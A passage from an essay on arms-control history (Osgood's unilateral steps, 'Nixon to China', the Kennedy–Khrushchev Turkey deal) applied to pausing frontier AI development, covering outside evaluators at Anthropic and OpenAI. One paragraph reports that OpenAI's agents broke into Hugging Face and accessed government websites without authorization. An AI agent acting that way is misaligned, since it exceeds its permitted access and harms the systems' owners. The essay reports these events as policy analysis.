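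The Reagan administration called the Soviet testing halt propaganda. It said that the Soviet Union had hurried through tests just before the halt began, and that the United States needed to test to modernize its weapons and keep them reliable. Instead of joining, it invited Soviet experts to Nevada to measure an American explosion. Most of the pressure on Gorbachev to resume testing came from his own generals and weapons designers, who were watching the Americans continue. Officials in Washington did not generally accuse him of being weak.

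Some Americans outside the Reagan administration did reply. In July 1986, scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental group, set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site, which weakened the argument that nobody could verify a halt. That August the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest tests, though it dropped the measure before Reagan met Gorbachev at Reykjavik in October. A unilateral step can therefore draw a response from others in a rival country even when its government refuses, but Gorbachev needed the government's agreement and did not get it.

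### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all of its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an answer.

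Gorbachev replied eight days later. He matched most of the list and added a one-year halt to nuclear tests and a cut of 700,000 troops. In January 1992 Bush and Yeltsin each announced further reductions. The two countries withdrew thousands of warheads without negotiating a treaty, which would probably have taken years.

Bush had won the Gulf War that spring and faced a collapsing rival, so hardly anyone thought he was acting out of weakness. In the same speech he asked Congress to keep paying for the B-2 bomber and missile defences. The drawback of such a quick exchange was that neither side agreed to inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises.

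### Which Soviet gestures Americans believed

American officials often had to judge Soviet gestures from poor evidence. Bowen opens his study of nine such gestures with a March 1972 conversation in which Nixon's chief arms negotiator told the president that the Soviet delegation was being more reasonable and drinking less.

By Bowen's count, officials correctly assessed two of three Soviet moves on strategic arms control, two of three troop reductions, and one of three attempts to ease tension more generally. Three of the four mistakes concerned the Soviet disarmament proposals of May 1955, that month's treaty under which Soviet troops left Austria, and a large troop cut in 1956. The fourth concerned the Basic Principles Agreement of 1972, a joint statement about how the superpowers should behave. Officials could be correct in doubting a gesture as well as in trusting one.

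Bowen thinks officials believed Soviet leaders who had put their own positions at risk. On this view, a government can make its population bear the harm of a failed gesture, but a leader who has defied the army or other powerful people at home will suffer personally. Gorbachev's 1988 cut of half a million troops is one of the gestures that officials judged correctly.

The test moratorium, which is not one of Bowen's nine cases, shows that the other side may not reciprocate a step even if it believes the step is sincere. For most of the moratorium, Gorbachev was defying people in his own military. Even an American official who was sure he meant it could have refused to join, because the United States wanted to test.

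### Why Washington and Moscow answered some steps

Whether a step was answered depended largely on how much the other side had to give up to match it. In 1963 both sides had already stopped testing in the atmosphere. In 1991 both governments wanted to bring small, scattered nuclear weapons under tighter control before the Soviet Union broke up. But in 1985 matching would have meant halting a programme the Reagan administration valued.

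The stronger side also moved first in 1963 and 1991, but in 1985 the economically weaker side did. This fits the laboratory results, but four cases are too few to separate the effect of strength from that of how easy the step was to match. Strength also could not guarantee a genuine reply. Moscow responded to Nixon's step by signing a treaty, and nobody could easily check whether it had done anything more.

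If these cases are a guide, a company or government that wants a reply on AI should begin with a step that its rival could copy without giving up much and that outsiders could confirm.

### Anthropic lets evaluators in

Anthropic's September promise to admit outside evaluators fits that description fairly well, and it resembles Osgood's procedure in being the first step of a published plan. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks, and considered them the key to verifying any later promise about pace. But he called on governments to make other leading companies admit evaluators too, rather than relying on goodwill for a reply.

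On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun receiving employee-like access. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it was commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, so it would let outsiders see more and report their conclusions. It was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of the team's findings.

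Three weeks later, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) summarized the main finding, which was that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. This was awkward for a company calling for a slowdown, so the report is good evidence that METR could publish findings unfavorable to Anthropic.

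Much less of the supporting evidence was made public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could share its broad conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing. Readers can therefore learn METR's conclusions but often cannot check the reasons for them, much as Coe and Vaynman's work on arms inspections would predict when secrets are valuable.

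### Did anyone match it?

Nine weeks after Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would examine its models, on narrower terms than Anthropic's.

| Evaluator | Company | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access, intended to be ongoing |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months, with access limited to agreed subjects |
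| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| METR | OpenAI | Records and checkpoints from one very large training run |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | A look inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

The details for Apollo come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and those for Transluce from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz describes the other two arrangements and concludes that the programme is welcome but does not keep Altman's promise. He reports that some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the access as much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

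Apollo won some useful rights. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

By Osgood's standard this counts as a reply, because he let the rival answer in its own way. But OpenAI faced other pressure besides Anthropic's example. Both companies had signed the White House Accord, which pledged them to work with outside evaluators, and Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's announcement cited the accord but did not mention Altman's earlier promise.

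Amodei has a different explanation for why rivals copy good practices. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few people do this, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and thinks it works best when the company setting the example is in the lead.

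That gives a company a commercial reason to reply, which governments in an arms race don't have. It also gives Anthropic a reason to stay in the lead, which means building more powerful models. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's example therefore draws others into two races, one towards better safety and one towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate, so he doubts that this is a good bargain.

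### Openness and restraint

Admitting outside evaluators does not by itself slow AI development. Anthropic roughly doubled its pace of development in the same year that it decided to admit METR.

An evaluator inside an AI company can still make restraint possible. If Anthropic said it had delayed a training run, a competitor could not check this independently, but the evaluator could confirm it. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons had no such confirmation, and Soviet officials apparently went on believing that the American weapons existed. METR's presence at both Anthropic and OpenAI could be especially useful, because METR could compare how the two companies keep a shared promise. To make that comparison, it would need OpenAI to give it access to much more than one training run.

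Openness is also easier to offer without looking weak. Inviting inspection suggests that a company has little to hide, whereas if it stops training, it may seem to have lost control or run out of money. Critics complained about how little the evaluators could see or publish, but did not portray either company as weak.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic's later steps did involve slowing down. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed a delay of at least six weeks, which moved pretraining of the company's next model from November to January (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also planned to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety and to replace some outside software with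 its own code (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*).

In the essay, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei was willing to extend the delay if necessary. Six weeks is a little under half of the 93 days by which the best Chinese open-weight model trailed Anthropic in early December, by Raschka's measure. But starting a training run six weeks late can delay the release by less than that, because a company can use the time to prepare a more efficient run. The 14-day wait before a new model can help build its successors probably slows a company less, since researchers can keep using the previous model.

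OpenAI slowed down before Anthropic did. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused some of its training for two weeks, and its largest planned runs were still on hold in mid-August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also attributed the slowdown to early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. In September OpenAI disclosed that agents had accessed government websites without authorization, and it again paused training of its most advanced models. The following week it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

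These pauses may have set OpenAI back as much as Anthropic's delay set Anthropic back, but observers could more easily see them as repairs. A company that stops because its own system has just misbehaved reveals little about whether it would stop for the sake of an agreement. Anthropic's delay is somewhat better evidence because, by Amodei's account, nothing had gone wrong. But stronger protection against theft benefits Anthropic whether or not anyone else slows down.

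A few hours after Amodei's November essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human abilities, and loosen them as safety methods improve. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI had published its own scores the week before. They also recalled that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

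OpenAI answered Anthropic's delay with a proposal and a reminder of its own earlier pause. Publishing the scores was also a small unilateral step that other companies could easily copy.

### Can a cheap step persuade anyone?

Suppose a competitor thinks there is a 20% chance that Anthropic is sincere, meaning that it would slow down substantially if others did. The competitor also thinks a sincere company would take a step like the six-week delay 90% of the time, while a company that only wants the credit would take it 60% of the time. The delay should then raise the competitor's estimate from 20% to 27%. A step that is safe for a sincere company is usually safe for an insincere one too, so it can't be very persuasive evidence of sincerity.

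Osgood's answer was to take many steps. If each were independent evidence of the same strength, five of them would raise the estimate to about 65%. In practice they are not independent, because a company that takes one easy step for the publicity will probably take the next. A series of steps is persuasive only if the later ones require enough sacrifice that a company seeking only credit would stop.

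Anthropic's steps do not yet form such a series. Amodei revealed the training delay after the company had decided on it, so competitors had no chance to plan a matching delay. He has not said what Anthropic would do next if a competitor adopted a waiting period, or if none did.

The 14-day wait would be a natural first step, since Amodei has recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry. Anthropic could announce that it will wait 30 days once another leading laboratory waits 14, and 60 days once that laboratory waits 30, with evaluators at each company confirming the dates. A competition lawyer might object that this looks like an invitation to collude, and advise the company to ask the Justice Department first. The American and Chinese governments could offer each other similar steps without that legal risk, starting with a small one such as advance notice of their largest training runs.

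## Who makes the proposal

Richard Nixon had been known as a fierce anti-communist since the 1940s, and that reputation protected him from charges of weakness when he visited Beijing in 1972 and began to repair relations with China. Americans still say that only Nixon could go to China, meaning that a leader known for favouring force (a hawk) can make offers to a rival that would badly damage a leader known for favouring accommodation (a dove).

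### Why voters believe a hawk

Cukierman and Tommasi (1998), in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, explain the saying by what voters don't know. A government has specialists to tell it whether a deal with a rival is likely to work, but voters have to judge from the proposal itself, and they aren't sure how much it reflects the leader's own preferences. A dove may propose a deal because conditions favour one or just because he likes deals. A hawk dislikes them, so if he proposes one, voters can infer that he has a good reason.

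Suppose voters think a limit on AI has a 50% chance of being sound. They expect a dove to propose it 90% of the time if it is sound and 60% of the time if it isn't. They expect a hawk to propose it 50% of the time if it is sound and 5% of the time if it isn't. A dove's proposal should then raise their estimate that the limit is sound to 60%, while a hawk's should raise it to 91%.

The effect depends on the size of the change. In an earlier draft, Cukierman and Tommasi (1995) modelled an election and found that a party is more likely than its opponents to propose moderate versions of the policies it has always favoured, but less likely to propose extreme versions. A dove might therefore find it easier than a hawk to make a small concession to a rival, but harder to make a large one. Hawks also have a greater advantage when such changes are rarely needed, when the leader needs majority support,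 and when voters must decide long before they see the results. A long pause in AI development would probably meet all these conditions in the United States.

Kenneth Schultz's *The Politics of Risking Peace* (2005) is about which leaders will risk cooperating with a rival they don't trust. Michael Goldfien of the US Naval War College takes up the argument in *To Agree or Not to Agree* (2025). When the leader of a hawkish party tries diplomacy, he moves towards the centre, which may win him votes. A dove who does the same confirms what his critics say about him, so he has a reason to act tougher than he is. When trust is low, the leader who most wants a deal may therefore risk the most by proposing it.

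### Testing the hawk's advantage

*Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks, 2019) used survey experiments and found that hawks are better placed at home than doves to start a reconciliation. Mattes and Weeks describe the main experiment in *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban* (Good Authority, 2020). In the spring of 2017, 1,200 American adults read about a fictional president in 2027 who faced a dispute with China over the Arctic. The researchers randomly described him as a hawk or a dove, and separately as a Democrat or a Republican. Half the respondents read that he had withdrawn American troops and cancelled military exercises, and the other half read that he had changed nothing.

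The withdrawal raised disapproval of the dove by 35.4 percentage points and of the hawk by 12. That 23-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since the margin of error is about 11 points at most with about 300 people in each of the four groups. Respondents were more confident that the hawk's policy served the national interest, and they more often saw him as a moderate.

Mattes and Weeks then told respondents how China had reacted. If China took advantage of the withdrawal, both presidents lost approval, the dove much more than the hawk. If China responded with friendship, the hawk had higher approval than if he had done nothing, but respondents still penalized the dove.

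The presidents in the experiment withdrew troops without getting anything in return, which is closer to a one-sided pause than to a mutual limit. A conditional offer would presumably do less damage to either type of leader, and the gap between them might shrink. The experiment is good evidence that a leader's reputation changes how Americans judge a concession, but it can't be used to estimate the size of the effect for AI. Even the hawk lost 12 points before anyone knew how China would respond, so a hawkish reputation doesn't fully protect a leader who makes a concession.

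### How a dove buys an endorsement

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, argue that doves can make the same agreements as hawks but have to give up more at home to get them, a difference they call a ratification premium. If the Democrat Hubert Humphrey had beaten Nixon in 1968, they write, he could have gone to China, but "his ticket would have been more expensive".

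Their model starts from how people weigh military strength against everything else a country could spend its resources on. A person's satisfaction is

U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

where m is the share of resources the country devotes to its military, f is the rival's share, and g is how much the person values an advantage over the rival. Hawks have a high g. Suppose the country spends 20% and the rival 10%. A hawk with a g of 0.9 is content with 20%, and would cut only if the rival did. If the rival halved its effort, he would want to go down to about 16%. A dove with a g of 0.4 would like to spend 10% even if the rival cut nothing.

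Senators can infer from a hawk's signature on a treaty that he expects the rival to comply, but not from a dove's, because a dove wants the cuts anyway. The problem affects only presidents dovish enough to want, even without a treaty, cuts as deep as the Senate would approve. Senators can still believe a milder dove, while a president who is too hawkish won't sign any treaty.

Most senators lack the time and expertise to evaluate an arms treaty, so they follow colleagues who specialize in defence. These specialists tend to be more hawkish than the Senate as a whole and may want smaller arms cuts than the president does. The president can win a specialist's endorsement with a concession, usually higher military spending in an area the treaty doesn't cover. A favour unrelated to defence would look unseemly and make the endorsement less convincing.

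Other senators can believe an endorsement even when they know the president gave a concession to get it. Suppose a hawkish senator would want a concession worth at least 3 to endorse a treaty she knows is sound, and at least 10 to endorse one she knows is dangerous. If she accepts 4, her colleagues can conclude that the treaty is sound, but only if they can see how much she accepted.

Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of treaties with Moscow, each pair signed by one Republican president and one Democrat.

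| Treaty | President | What he gave the hawks | Result in the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon | A new submarine, a new bomber and other spending, most of which he already wanted | 88–2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter | Growth in defence spending of about 4%, up from the 3% he had requested | Withdrawn before a vote |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | George W. Bush | Very little | Unanimous |
| New START, 2010 | Obama | $85 billion over ten years to modernize nuclear weapons | 71–26 |

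To get the SALT II treaty through the Senate, Carter needed the support of Sam Nunn, a hawkish Democrat whom other senators trusted on military matters. Nunn asked for real increases in defence spending of at least 4 to 5% a year. Carter resisted for months, then announced about 4% on 12 December 1979. Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and after that Carter could not realistically offer any concession that would persuade senators the treaty was safe. Dan Caldwell, who wrote a history of the debate, thinks the Senate would have approved the treaty if it had voted in August.

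The last two treaties are the better comparison because their terms were so similar. No senator voted against Bush's treaty, although it had no inspection rules of its own, while barely a third of Republicans supported Obama's, which had new ones. Michael McFaul, who worked on Obama's treaty in the White House, said that Bush could have told legislators to trust him, but that they doubted Obama had made the best deal he could. However, Russia had also invaded Georgia in 2008, and by the time of Obama's treaty the parties were further apart and Republicans had gained seats in the midterm elections. In the model, a senator who dislikes the president's party behaves just like one who is more hawkish, so the opposition Obama faced may partly reflect his party.

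The full list of treaties is weaker evidence. Since 1945, presidents have signed 15 major nuclear and conventional arms agreements that were either with Moscow or open to all countries. Republicans signed nine, all of which eventually won approval, and Democrats signed six, of which four did. If party made no difference, there would still be a one-in-seven chance that Democrats had signed both of the agreements that failed.

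### Safeguards for the test ban

President Kennedy also needed the support of hawks in 1963. He wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but he believed the Senate would not ratify a treaty without the backing of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. According to Miller's *Politics over Promise* (1984), he settled for a limited treaty because he couldn't persuade them to support a complete ban.

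In return for supporting even the limited treaty, the Chiefs asked for a vigorous programme of underground testing, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere at short notice, and better means of detecting Soviet violations. Kennedy agreed and gave the Senate's leaders written assurances. Henry Jackson, a Democrat whom hawks in both parties trusted, endorsed the treaty, and it passed by 80 votes to 19.

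The safeguards countered the charge of naivety by keeping the United States prepared for Soviet cheating. They also kept underground testing going, with hundreds of American tests over the next three decades. The treaty therefore reduced fallout but did much less to slow the development of weapons.

Obama's money for nuclear modernization played a similar part in 2010. He promised $80 billion when he sent New START to the Senate, and raised the total after the midterms to win over Jon Kyl, a Republican who had long opposed arms control. His officials contacted Kyl at least 30 times, but Kyl refused to endorse the treaty. Obama kept the money in place and won endorsements from another Republican senator, Bob Corker, and five former Republican secretaries of state. A president who announces a concession before securing an endorsement may have to offer more later, or may never get the endorsement.

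Military support isn't always enough either. President Clinton had the backing of the Joint Chiefs and his own safeguards when the Senate voted on a complete test ban in 1999, but only 7% of Republicans voted for it, and it failed by 48 votes to 51.

### Reagan's partner was a dove

Ronald Reagan had built his political career on anti-communism and had attacked earlier presidents for seeking better relations with Moscow. That reputation helped him win support for the 1987 missile treaty, which the Senate approved by 93 votes to 5. Americans' approval of his policy towards the Soviet Union rose when he sought cooperation, although their approval of Jimmy Carter's had fallen as Carter did the same.

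But Mikhail Gorbachev was a dove and behaved like one. Goldfien argues that this didn't hurt him because he didn't face voters. A hawk's advantage comes from being able to persuade voters who know less than he does. The officials who could remove Gorbachev knew a great deal about foreign affairs, so they didn't need a hawk's word that a deal was wise. He could replace his hard-line foreign minister and press ahead.

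Nixon met Gorbachev in 1986 and advised him to deal with Reagan instead of waiting for a softer president. Gorbachev later wrote that Reagan's most important quality was that he had the trust of the American people. Reagan, in turn, saw a Soviet leader who wanted agreements and could carry them out. Goldfien finds the same pairing in the late 1970s, when Anwar Sadat of Egypt, an autocratic dove, made peace with Menachem Begin of Israel, an elected hawk.

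Both cases ended in agreement, so they can't show how often such pairs fail or how other pairs fare. The labels are also disputable. Sadat launched a surprise attack on Israel in 1973, and Cukierman and Tommasi count him among the hawks who made peace. If scholars disagree about Sadat decades later, voters and rivals at the time may disagree too.

A hawk's offer can also be harder to believe abroad. In a 2021 survey experiment, Americans read that a Russian leader had closed one of Russia's seven Arctic bases, while the United States had nine. About 30% wanted to close American bases in return when the leader was a hawk, compared with about 46% when he was a dove. They were also 31 percentage points more likely to believe that the dove wanted peace. When another group read that Russia was the stronger side in the Arctic, few people wanted to reciprocate with either leader. A hawkish reputation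 that protects an American president at home could therefore make Beijing suspect a trick, unless Chinese officials reason as Gorbachev did and prefer a leader who can carry out an agreement.

### Hawks who make peace too often

If hawks regularly made deals, voters would eventually stop seeing them as hawks. In the earlier example, a hawk's proposal was convincing because he would almost never propose an unsound limit. Suppose voters came to expect him to propose 80% of sound limits and 40% of unsound ones. His proposal would then raise their estimate that the limit was sound from 50% to only 67%, slightly more than the 60% after a dove's proposal.

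Reagan began to lose some of his protection in this way. In 1987 the conservative activist Howard Phillips called him "a useful idiot for Soviet propaganda". The attack didn't stop the missile treaty, but a hawk with less credibility, or one negotiating his third agreement, might have struggled.

Leaders' reputations as hawks or doves seem to change slowly, however. Kreps and colleagues suggest that voters hear about a treaty but not about the military spending that a dove promised to get it. A Democrat can therefore leave office with a reputation for cutting arms despite increasing military spending overall. In a YouGov poll that fits this account, only 13% of Americans described Carter as a hawk, and 22% described Obama as one. Even Lyndon Johnson, who escalated the war in Vietnam, was called a hawk by only 33%. The poll didn't define the terms, though, and many people may not have known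 what they meant.

A more serious objection is that most hawks never make a proposal. In the same example, the hawk proposed only half of the sound deals, while the dove proposed nine in ten. A country that waits for a hawk will hear fewer proposals, though they will be more convincing. A dove who can find a credible endorser may achieve more, even after giving the endorser something in return.

### Ireland's resolutions

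Sometimes a third country can make the proposal instead of either rival. In October 1958 Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, asked the United Nations General Assembly to recognize the danger of nuclear weapons spreading to more countries. Ireland had no nuclear weapons and belonged to neither NATO nor the Warsaw Pact. The key paragraph of his draft resolution won 37 votes with none against, but 44 countries abstained, and Aiken withdrew the draft.

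Aiken came back each year with a revised text. In 1959 the United States voted for it and the Soviet Union abstained, objecting that it would let Americans station weapons in allied countries. In 1960 the Soviet Union voted for a new version and the United States abstained, because nobody could verify the pledge it called for. In December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted a third version. It called on countries with nuclear weapons not to hand over control of them, and on other countries not to acquire them. These became the central obligations of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and Aiken was the first to sign it in Moscow.

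Because the resolution was Ireland's, Washington and Moscow could each reject one version and support the next without appearing to have made or withdrawn an offer. Observers could infer much less about a superpower's nerve from its vote for a popular Irish resolution than from a proposal of its own. Neither rival had written the text, so it also avoided reactive devaluation, the tendency to discount a proposal because an adversary made it.

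The resolutions didn't settle the hardest question, which was how far the United States could share nuclear weapons with its allies. The two governments didn't agree on that between themselves until 1967. Aiken's idea was also unusually easy for them to like because it mainly restricted other countries, whereas a limit on frontier AI would restrict the two leading countries themselves.

Scientists can play a similar part, with similar limits. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and agreed on the design of a network for detecting nuclear tests. This gave the American and Soviet governments a plan that neither had to present as its own concession, but it lasted only as long as both accepted the science behind it. A few months later, the United States produced new data suggesting that the network would miss more underground explosions than the experts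 had thought, and the argument over inspections resumed.

### Candidates for AI

President Trump's position on AI seems similar to Nixon's on China. He has called the danger a hoax and rejected a slowdown, so if he proposed a limit, Americans might reasonably conclude that something had alarmed him. Research on hawks supports this reasoning. But Nixon had never promised to keep China isolated at all costs, while Trump has repeatedly promised to keep America's lead in AI. In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, breaking a threat lowered a president's approval by 22 points. If that penalty were added to the 12 points that the hawk lost in the Arctic experiment, Trump would lose about as much as a dove who had promised nothing. The two experiments measured different things, so the sum only suggests that a hawk's earlier promises could cancel most of his advantage.

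A president with a softer reputation would need endorsers, and military and intelligence chiefs have the best historical record in that role. They could testify that inspectors would catch Chinese cheating, or that a slower pace would leave American forces strong enough. Their testimony would be less persuasive if the president had recently appointed them for their loyalty. The president would also need legislators with independent knowledge of AI, and it isn't clear that Congress has many. Much of the relevant information belongs to AI companies, so government testers at CAISI might have to supply the kind of expertise that Senators Nunn and Jackson had on weapons.

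The obvious concession to hawks would be more money for military AI and cyber defence, but this could easily defeat the purpose of a limit. A data centre built for the armed forces could train the kind of model that the limit was meant to delay, whereas underground tests under the 1963 treaty didn't put fallout back into the air. Moscow doesn't seem to have objected to the spending that Carter and Obama promised, but Beijing might well object to more spending on military AI. A careful agreement would have to count military computing too.

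Among company executives, the most persuasive supporter would be someone with a record of opposing limits. Dario Amodei has warned about AI for years, so people learn little about the danger when he asks for a slower pace. If Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who opposes a slowdown, supported a cap on large training runs, that would be much stronger evidence that he had seen a reason for one. Because a cap would go against Nvidia's interest in selling chips, his support would also raise less suspicion of regulatory capture. Nobody has tested whether voters or senators respond to executives as they do to hawkish presidents.

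Middle powers could try Aiken's method by proposing a draft that calls for the same restraint from the United States and China. China has said it prefers to discuss AI safety at the United Nations, and an American president could vote for a resolution without accepting the international agency that Speaker Johnson opposes. This is conjecture from one precedent, and that one took ten years from Aiken's first resolution to the treaty, whereas Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. A middle power would save time by starting with a text that officials in both capitals had already seen and quietly agreed not to oppose.

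## Private offers

A government that worries more about looking weak to its own voters than to its rival can make its offer in private. Voters, legislators, investors and allies cannot punish an offer they never hear about. But the rival still has to ask why the government wants a limit.

Even in private, an offer makes a government look weaker if its rival thinks strong governments rarely make one. If strong governments stay silent mainly because of their voters, they should make offers more often in private than in public. An official in Beijing who understands American politics might therefore see less weakness in a private offer than in a public one. But the official might also take the private offer less seriously, because the proposer seems to risk nothing by making it.

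### Two arguments for secrecy

*Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki, 2007) models a crisis in which both the side making a threat and the side receiving it have a domestic audience. A public threat is more believable, as in Fearon's model, but it humiliates a leader who gives in to it. Kurizaki finds that a private threat can be just as compelling, because it is easier to obey even though it is less believable.

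Suppose the threatened country would lose 10 points by going to war and 5 by giving up what is in dispute. If the threat is public and certain to be carried out, the country loses 10 by resisting and 9 by yielding, counting 4 for humiliation. If the threat is private and has only a 60% chance of being carried out, the country loses 6 on average by resisting and 5 by yielding. Yielding is better by one point in both cases.

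Kurizaki's example is the dispute over Alaska's border with Canada, whose foreign relations Britain then handled. In 1903 President Theodore Roosevelt privately let British ministers know that he would impose his own line if a joint tribunal failed to agree on one. The British judge sided with the Americans, and the British government could present the result as a legal decision. A government that privately accepts an offer to limit AI gets the same protection from public criticism, although such an offer is not a threat.

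In *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors* (2013), Keren Yarhi-Milo argues that a private reassurance is credible when the leader making it faces strong opposition at home, because the rival could hurt the leader by revealing it. Suppose a leader would lose 10 points if the offer were exposed. A sincere leader hopes to gain 4 from a deal and expects only a 10% chance of exposure, because the rival has little reason to reveal the offer. The expected loss is 1. A leader who only wants to lull the rival hopes to gain 3, but expects a 50% chance that the rival will discover the trick and reveal the offer in revenge. The expected loss is 5, so only the sincere leader makes the offer. If exposure meant losing only 2 points, the dishonest leader's expected loss would be 1, and both leaders would make the offer.

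Yarhi-Milo tests the argument on Nixon's secret assurances to China in 1972 and on the Israeli-Palestinian talks that led to the 1993 Oslo accord. Both sides in the China case had reasons for secrecy. According to New Lines Magazine's *The Diplomatic Subterfuge That Led to the Dangerous Standoff Over Taiwan Today*, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told Premier Zhou Enlai that he wanted to "separate what we can say and what our policy is". Zhou agreed because he feared that party hardliners would attack him for speaking to the Americans at all.

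On this reasoning, a private offer from President Trump would be fairly believable, because he has called the slowdown a conspiracy and would be badly embarrassed if the offer became public. A president elected on a promise to slow AI would have little to hide, so making the offer privately would add less to its credibility.

### The missiles in Turkey

In October 1962 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He blockaded the island and demanded their removal. On 26 October Khrushchev suggested that he would withdraw them if the United States promised not to invade. The next day he publicly asked the United States to also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. That same day an American reconnaissance plane was shot down over Cuba, and pressure on Kennedy to attack grew.

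According to *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis* (Schwarz, 2013), the Jupiters were nearly useless as a deterrent because they sat above ground and took a long time to launch. Kennedy told his advisers that a swap "will look like a very fair trade" to any rational man. Khrushchev had already proposed the swap, so Kennedy only had to accept. But accepting in public would have shown NATO that Washington would give up an ally's missiles under threat, and congressional elections were ten days away.

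Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev accepting the terms of the first letter, and sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to deliver the rest of the offer in person to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. In Dobrynin's account, *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962), Robert Kennedy said that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty over Turkey except "the public discussion of the issue". He said that announcing a withdrawal would tear NATO apart, that the withdrawal would take four or five months, and that the president could say nothing about it publicly.

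Nine Americans, including the president, knew of the message. One of them, McGeorge Bundy, recalled in a memoir excerpted by the National Security Archive that any Soviet reference to the assurance would make it "null and void". Khrushchev announced on 28 October that he was withdrawing his missiles, and wrote privately to confirm the American half of the bargain. Robert Kennedy returned the letter, explaining, according to *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962), that if it ever surfaced it "could cause irreparable harm to my political career". Khrushchev then had to rely on Robert Kennedy's word, without the proof that, in Yarhi-Milo's theory, would have made the promise easier to believe.

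The Americans kept the trade out of their own files too. Robert Kennedy's *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962), addressed to the secretary of state, says that there could be "no quid pro quo". It originally added that the matter could be resolved satisfactorily in four or five months, but somebody crossed that sentence out by hand. The administration then had to persuade Italy and Turkey to give up their Jupiter missiles without telling them why, and by late January 1963 Turkey had agreed only in principle, according to the National Security Archive. The missiles left Turkey that April.

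Kennedy's private offer still showed Moscow that he was reluctant to go to war. His brother told Dobrynin that if the United States bombed the missile sites, the Soviet Union would undoubtedly retaliate in Europe. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, who published Dobrynin's cable in 1994, point out that this admission weakened the American threat. A bolder rival might have held out for more, but Khrushchev did not, perhaps because he also feared war and knew that the United States had, by Schwarz's count, about nine times as many nuclear weapons. A government can more easily admit its fears when its rival doesn't doubt its strength.

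### What the secret did to others

The arrangement protected Kennedy's image partly by damaging Khrushchev's. Khrushchev could tell his closest colleagues that he had won something in Turkey, but in public he appeared to have retreated in return for a vague promise about Cuba. He misled even allies, telling the Czechoslovak leader that he had dropped the demand about Turkey. When his colleagues removed him in 1964, Cuba was among their complaints. Fidel Castro learned of the deal in the spring of 1963, when Khrushchev read the wrong passage of a document aloud to him. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) recounts that this confirmed Castro's belief that the superpowers had used Cuba as a bargaining chip.

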